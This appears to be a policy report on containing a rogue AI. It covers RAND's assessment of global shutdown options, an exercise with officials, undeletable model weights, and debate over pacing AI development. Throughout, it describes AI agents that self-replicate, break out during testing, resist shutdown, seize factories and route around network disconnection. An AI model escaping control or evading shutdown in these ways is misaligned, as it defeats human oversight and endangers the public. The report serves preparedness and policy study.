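Once a rogue AI has spread around the world, shutting down one data centre may achieve little. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three extreme measures that might have worldwide effects and that the United States could conceivably attempt alone and at short notice. Vermeer considered only a catastrophic case, in which the AI threatens people on a large scale and can survive without human maintenance.

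The most destructive measure would use nuclear explosions in space to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer considers the effect on computers highly uncertain. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, large data centres may be particularly well protected, and nobody could learn the actual effect without causing such a pulse. The harm to people could be enormous, because the pulse might disable the power and communications they would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could hold, especially globally.

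The purpose of a worldwide internet shutdown would be to stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating, but it would also interrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and much else that depends on the internet. Vermeer judges it impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to help.

The main reason is that internet traffic can take another route when one fails. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and companies operate or plan more than 600 undersea cables. Satellites and large companies' private links provide further routes. Responders would have to close nearly all of these routes, because the AI might need only one. They would also need the cooperation of companies and governments in many countries, since no central office could give the order. Vermeer thinks that interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic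 might be more feasible, at least temporarily, but that a capable AI could find ways around the disruption.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Albert, Jeong and Barabási that their map of the internet broke into fragments once it lost a few of its best-connected networks. Vermeer agrees that a few major hubs carry a disproportionate share of traffic, and that losing them would cause serious disruption. But an AI could keep working inside any fragment that had enough computing power. A partial shutdown might give people more time to respond, particularly to a large model, which takes longer to copy over a slow connection. It would not remove any copies, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

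Vermeer's last option is to use specialised AI tools, some to compete with the rogue AI for computing power and others to find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, although they are still speculative. The defenders' tools could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to gather computing power from scattered machines. However, a tool independent enough to defeat a capable AI might itself escape control. An off switch would reduce that risk, but the rogue AI could exploit it.

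Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that countries would do better to plan a joint response before a crisis. Vermeer's pessimism applies only to the worst case, because the paper deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres, which Vermeer expects to be the better choice where officials can identify specific targets. Colgan and colleagues show that the United States is not ready to carry out even these milder measures quickly.

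### What happened when countries cut off the internet

Governments have shut down most of the internet within their own borders. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country's networks disappeared from the global internet within an hour. One provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for a few more days. Service returned after about five days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost at at least $90 million, excluding wider losses to businesses that depended on the internet.

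In November 2019 Iran cut its connections with the outside world to around 5% of their normal level and kept most of them closed for about a week. Parts of its domestic network still worked, so some local services could continue.

Both governments had authority over the companies that connected their countries to the rest of the world, but a global shutdown would have no such authority behind it. Their aim was also easier to achieve, because a government that wants to stop protesters from organising can tolerate a few remaining connections, while a rogue AI might exploit them. In the worm simulations by Moore and colleagues, a few small gaps were enough to defeat a quarantine.

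A national shutdown also leaves the computers running. If a copy of the AI were already inside Iran, cutting the foreign links would separate it from copies elsewhere, but that copy could still use the domestic network. The Egyptian and Iranian cases are therefore better evidence about what countries can endure for a few days than about whether they could contain an AI.

### Known data centres and private machines

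The ladder is most useful when the AI is confined to data centres that officials already know about. Officials can then look up the operator, apply to a court and, if necessary, send someone to the building. This process may be too slow, but it can be completed. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that most of the world's AI processing power is still concentrated in relatively few large data centres, which makes this kind of search much easier.

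On private machines, officials would have to repeat the process for every owner, without a full list of owners or a way to know when they had finished. They might also need to act in many countries at once. This is why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, distinguishes sharply between the two cases.

A model may be harder to contain than the computing needed to train it suggests. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised processors, but only a few are then needed to run it. A government trying to prevent the training of a dangerous model could concentrate on the largest data centres. Once the model existed, the government would also have to watch far smaller sites.

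A developer cannot recall released weights because they are an ordinary computer file. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who downloads the file has a complete working copy and can use it without the developer's permission or servers. The developer can delete the original, withdraw the licence or ask people to stop using the model, but the copies remain. A court could order a known owner to delete a copy, but could not check whether that person had already made another.

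Even a model that its developer never released is hard to delete with certainty. Barnett explains that normal training spreads copies of the weights across many processors and saves many intermediate versions. A developer might delete all of them and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. He calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". If the developer had shared the weights with only a small group, authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, but the same uncertainty about deletion would remain.

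An open-weight model is not a rogue AI merely because nobody can recall it. Someone still has to run it, and Barnett does not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous. Barnett also expects that some future systems able to copy themselves and resist shutdown might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm. But if people discover a serious danger only after release, they cannot remove the model from circulation. They can still limit the harm by fixing the flaws it exploits or by denying it computing power on machines they control.

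Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, and the paper argues for keeping that option open. But the point about released weights follows from how easily people can copy files, so it holds whether or not one accepts that policy.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

A response depends on officials' decisions as well as on laws and equipment. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025 with different participants. The 50 participants included 17 current or former US officials, seven of whom had held top positions. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, participants played the president's senior national security advisers.

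In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack of unknown origin struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The agents had taken over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

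The participants found it hard to plan a response before they knew who the attacker was. If it was China, they thought the United States should prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they would quickly need China's help. They could hardly do both, so they looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The Hugging Face incident suggests that their uncertainty about the attacker was realistic, since the company announced the breach without knowing whose model had caused it.

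The participants also did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, which companies would have to help, or how much harm their emergency measures would do. All four groups asked whether the government could shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into equipment, because an AI that had taken over a machine might ignore a remote command. Others worried that such switches could create security and civil rights problems.

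The groups wanted experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. One group realised that the AI might have compromised the telephone and computer networks that officials would use to coordinate their response, so it asked for a separate means of communication. All the groups wanted a channel to the Chinese government set up before a crisis. They also wanted a detailed response plan, which they thought the United States did not have.

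Planning would not have settled every disagreement. Some participants thought the government might have to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery. The two groups that discussed the question agreed only that officials would have to communicate clearly with the public.

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI. That opinion deserves limited weight, because RAND's scenario had the agents spread all over the world by the second half of the exercise, whatever the participants recommended in the first. The exercise therefore could not test whether isolating a few data centres early would have helped. RAND also recruited the participants from government and research organisations, not from the cloud companies and utilities whose engineers would have to carry out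 much of a shutdown.

Exercises like this are useful for finding missing powers and plans. If experienced officials ask for a list of machines to disconnect and nobody can say whether one exists, that is worth knowing, however unlikely the scenario. Legal analysis can be just as useful, since one missing power can delay a shutdown even if everyone agrees it is necessary. A finding is more convincing when different groups run into the same problem, as they did in all four sessions with targeted shutdowns.

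Neither the studies nor the exercise can give the probability that a shutdown would succeed. The outcome of RAND's four sessions was fixed, so they did not test whether a response would work. Colgan and colleagues list ways in which each rung could fail without estimating how often it would, and Vermeer identifies conditions for success without assigning them probabilities. A drill in which a utility and a data centre disconnected some machines would at least show how long disconnection takes. RAND plans to repeat its exercise with some of the tools that participants asked for, which could show whether those tools lead to different decisions, but not whether they would work against a real AI system.

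## Should the timing of AI development depend on infrastructure?

If a rogue AI would be harder to contain in a more automated world, the timing of advanced AI matters. Advanced AI might be safer if it arrives soon, before people build more data centres, robots and automated systems that it could use. Or it might be safer if developers slow down until networks are more secure and governments know how to order a shutdown. Both positions have serious defenders, but most of them base their arguments on computing power or the state of safety research, and very few on how closely networks are connected.

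### The case for an early arrival

A reader commenting on Hadshar and Lintz's *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) gives the plainest version of the infrastructure argument. The reader suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could be safer if it arrives early because there is "less AI integration in society, no robots in every home".

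The comment goes no further, but the argument has some force. Vermeer's worst case was an AI that could survive without human maintenance, which presumably requires robots able to run power stations and replace broken computers. An AI that escaped today would still depend on people for electricity and spare parts. Hospital and port staff also remember some of the manual methods they would need during a shutdown. As automation spreads, an escaped AI would depend less on people, and staff would remember less of how to work manually.

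A better-known argument concerns hardware overhang, which exists when developers could quickly build much more capable AI with existing computing power. Suppose governments banned progress in AI for five years while chipmakers kept improving their chips. When the ban ended, developers could train far larger models almost immediately, and everyone else would have little time to adapt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He thought it safest for AGI to come soon and for the takeoff, the period in which AGI leads to much more powerful systems, to be slow. He wrote that an early start made a slow takeoff more likely, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

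Hadshar and Lintz tried to reconstruct the strongest form of this view, although neither fully accepts it. A gradual takeoff is safer than a sudden one because safety research and regulation have time to keep up. In 2023 a gradual takeoff also looked easier to arrange than it would be later, because there were only a handful of leading developers, all Western, and training took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it. A month during takeoff is also more useful than a month beforehand, because researchers can study very powerful systems directly. It could therefore make sense to use up an overhang deliberately, giving up some time now for more time later.

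Some of this argument is out of date, because Chinese companies such as Z.ai now release capable open-weight models, so coordination would already have to include more countries. It also assumes that researchers can make AI systems safe during the takeoff, which Hadshar and Lintz say is the part they understand least.

Containment depends more on the computing power needed to run a model than on the power needed to train it. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 processors but could run it on about eight. If governments limited training while ordinary computing kept spreading, an AI that escaped would have more and more computers to copy itself to. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions an extreme case in which a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can govern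 them. Anthropic's experiment with television boxes makes this case easier to imagine, though the model it used was small and slow.

### Would a pause really end in a sudden jump?

AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an overhang causes rapid progress only if the limit on AI ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if they can then catch up with where they would have been without it. Raising a ceiling on training gradually would avoid a sudden end. Catching up completely is also unlikely, because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next one. Without new models, they would have less revenue, less investment and weaker AI tools for their research.

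Estimates of how much hardware would improve during a pause in AI development can be too high. A reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* imagined a three-year pause in which the chipmaker Nvidia released three new generations of graphics processors. If each was four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. But the generation the reader used as a guide took about two years to arrive, and at that pace three years would bring an eightfold improvement, which is still large.

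History offers little support for the worry. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for similar jumps in other technologies and concluded there were none. A reader replied on the AI Impacts website that AI may be different, because progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, while progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

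*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that a pause would do harm from the weaker claim that it would help less than people hope. An overhang can easily support the weaker claim, but it supports the stronger one only if the jump in capabilities after the pause would do more damage than the pause had prevented.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, reject the argument for hurrying in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* They doubt that using all available hardware would keep progress gradual. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might design better chips and algorithms, and the same hardware could then run a thousand such systems. They also note that the large amount of hardware used to train a model can run copies of it once training ends.

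*Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* criticises Altman for seeking vast amounts of new computing power, and its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Altman's conduct is inconsistent with his argument but doesn't refute it. If idle hardware is the danger, however, building fewer chips would be a more direct remedy than building AI faster. The reader of Hadshar and Lintz who mentioned household robots also thought cutting chip production might be easier to coordinate, because chipmaking depends on a fragile supply chain that a few companies could slow down for everyone.

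Hurrying AI development has another weakness for containment, because the AI will still exist when the robots and data centres come, and it will probably help people build them sooner. Hurrying therefore postpones the combination of advanced AI and dense infrastructure only if people then choose to build the infrastructure slowly. Otherwise, its main benefit is a short period in which people can practise containment while mistakes are easier to correct.

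### The case for slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which Amodei made his botnet forecast, is mainly about what developers could do with more time. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares doing that research on the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believes an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

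Amodei proposes pacing AI development in three ways. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

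In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, reach a given level of AI capability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists the group's options, including a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a rule that developers may use only older models to help with their research. The group also suggests capping each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at, for example, 1% a month.

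Gan then calculates how productive safety research must be for such promises to hold. The model separates the danger of having a powerful AI in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on how far its abilities advance. Slowing down adds months of the first danger and does not by itself reduce the second. It lowers the total only if safety research is productive enough during the added time.

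In Gan's main scenario, which relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, AI at full speed goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control along the way. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the leader can take at most 30 months. Without safety research, the danger by the end would be 57 times the permitted monthly level, so research must halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the total is 17.2 months, which is within the deadline. But if safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the safety limit and the deadline.

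In Gan's model, an AI of a given ability is equally dangerous at any date, so infrastructure plays no part. Suppose instead that growing infrastructure made any given AI 12% more dangerous each year. Over 30 months the danger would rise by about a third, and researchers would need at least 18.4 months instead of 17.2. On these assumptions, infrastructure affects timing somewhat, but the productivity of safety research affects it much more.

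Growing computing power, the source of the overhang worry, also helps the lab in this model. The lab's computing power quadruples during a year of safety research, so it can then carry out the postponed development with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even if research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5–10%.

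Bostrom also makes the value of delay depend on safety progress, but considers only the interests of people alive today. In the simplest version, the best number of years to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the chance that launching AGI now would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The yearly death rates without and with successful AGI are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400 because he expects AGI to cure ageing. If the logarithm is zero or negative, people should not wait at all.

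Under the formula, a long delay makes sense when safety work reduces risk slowly, but not so slowly that people would die waiting for very little improvement. With an initial risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if safety work removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is about nine years if the work removes 10% a year, about four years if it removes 50%, and under two years if it removes 90%.

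Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the real system. He therefore advises developers to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This only works if they can contain the system while they study it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out during a test, so a system can be dangerous even while its deployment is paused.

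In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for faster development abhorrent. Bostrom acknowledges that counting future generations could justify much longer delays, and he does not claim that the paper settles what governments should do.

### Building the defences first

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first, an idea he calls differential technological development. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to the book, he also argued that faster progress in computer hardware is probably not something to celebrate. For containment, the principle would favour developing better tools for finding and isolating a rogue AI before adding more automation that could give it resources.

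In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed accelerating technologies that favour defenders over attackers, including more secure software and better protection against pandemics, without giving a few people control over everyone else. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested designing industrial AI chips that need regular authorisation to keep running. In an emergency, authorities could then cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. This might stop a large model in a data centre, but he would exempt consumer hardware, so a small model could keep running on household devices.

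Buterin comes closest to basing his argument on infrastructure, because he wants people to secure the systems that an attacker would target. Amodei also worries about the internet, and he warned in June 2026 that leading models could disrupt critical infrastructure. But he would use the extra time mainly to make AI models safer, not to make networks easier to defend. The introduction to the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* mentions other precautions, such as better security at biological laboratories. Gan, Bostrom and the AI Futures Project base their arguments on safety in general, and Altman bases his on computing power. The two clearest links between timing and a rogue AI's surroundings are the readers' comments about household robots and about escape to other computers.

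### When would delay reduce exposure?

Delay makes infrastructure safer only if defences improve faster than exposure grows, which can easily go either way. To use invented figures, suppose 20% of 1,000 connected devices are insecure. If the total grows by 12% a year, there will be 1,405 devices after three years.

| | At the start | After 3 years, with fast improvement | After 3 years, with slow improvement |
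|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | 1,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Insecure share | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Insecure devices | 200 | 140 | 239 |
| Insecure devices compared with the start | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.19 |

Average security improves in both cases, but if it improves slowly, a rogue AI would still find more insecure devices than before. The insecure share would have to fall to 14.2% to keep the number of insecure devices from rising.

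Making every new device secure would only just achieve this, because the 200 old ones would still be in use. To reduce the number of insecure devices to 140, owners would also have to repair or replace 60 of the old ones. If all 200 were industrial devices that wore out evenly over 25 years, only 24 would wear out in three years.

More efficient AI models could cancel the improvement. Suppose one device in 20 is powerful enough to help run a dangerous model at the start, and one in 10 three years later. Even with fast improvement, the number of devices that are both insecure and powerful enough would rise from 10 to 14. A pause on larger models might not prevent this, since researchers could keep making small models more efficient.

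Nobody can do this calculation reliably with real figures, because connectivity has no agreed measure and published counts of connected objects differ about fivefold depending on what they include. Devices also differ in importance. At Maersk, one administrator's account mattered more than most of the company's computers. If a government allowed more advanced AI only once the insecure share fell below some limit, developers and regulators could argue indefinitely about how to count it.

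More connections can also improve security. If the new connections deliver patches and warnings, they may be why the insecure share falls from 20% to 10%. A rule that delays AI development until infrastructure is repaired could discourage those repairs if it treats every connection as a danger.

### Rivals and the cost of waiting

Competition may not allow a delay of three years. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Within a year, companies could withdraw unnecessary administrator access, divide their networks and rehearse a shutdown, but replacing a generation of industrial controllers would take far longer.

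Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies limit their speed, except where this would put them behind a clearly less cautious competitor. The exception makes the commitment easier to accept, but every company may think its competitors are less cautious. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause and use some of its lead to take precautions, since the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks current leads are only a few months.

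Waiting also postpones AI's benefits. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many from causes that advanced AI might eventually prevent. This is an upper limit on the deaths a day's delay could cause, since even a very capable AI would need time to develop and distribute treatments. In Gan's scenario, the year of safety research and the slower service that follows reduce the value customers receive over five years by 13%.

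Bostrom warns that if governments paused development too early and the pause seemed to achieve nothing, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might also move to less cautious countries or secret military projects. Secrecy would be especially harmful for containment, because outsiders could not look up the data centre or contact the developer.

### Improving infrastructure at any pace

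Governments and companies can make containment easier without agreeing on when advanced AI should arrive. They can divide networks so that one compromised account cannot reach everything, keep manual fallbacks for essential services and require manufacturers to provide updates for their devices. These measures would help whether AI arrived early or late. They would also be useful if no AI ever went rogue, because they limit the damage from criminals, worms and ordinary outages.

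Some of these measures could take effect within a year, if rivals allowed a delay that long. Maersk's former technology chief thought that restricting administrator access would have prevented most of the company's infections, and this requires neither new computers nor an agreement with other countries. Manual fallbacks may take longer, because staff need training and regular practice.

Dividing networks can hinder repairs, since an isolated factory may miss an urgent patch. Operators could keep a narrow, closely watched connection for updates, although NotPetya and the faulty CrowdStrike file both arrived as updates.

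The owners of the devices that most need attention may have the least motivation to secure them. A company that loses a day's business to an outage has a reason to pay for security, but the owner of a hijacked television box may notice nothing while the harm falls on someone else. Governments would probably have to make manufacturers or sellers responsible for security, and this would do little about the millions of boxes already in people's homes.

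Better infrastructure would help least against an AI that runs on its developer's own computers with valid login details. OpenAI's agents were in that position for part of July, and the company needed better monitoring and a faster decision to stop them. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could check for both, and companies can admit them without slowing development.
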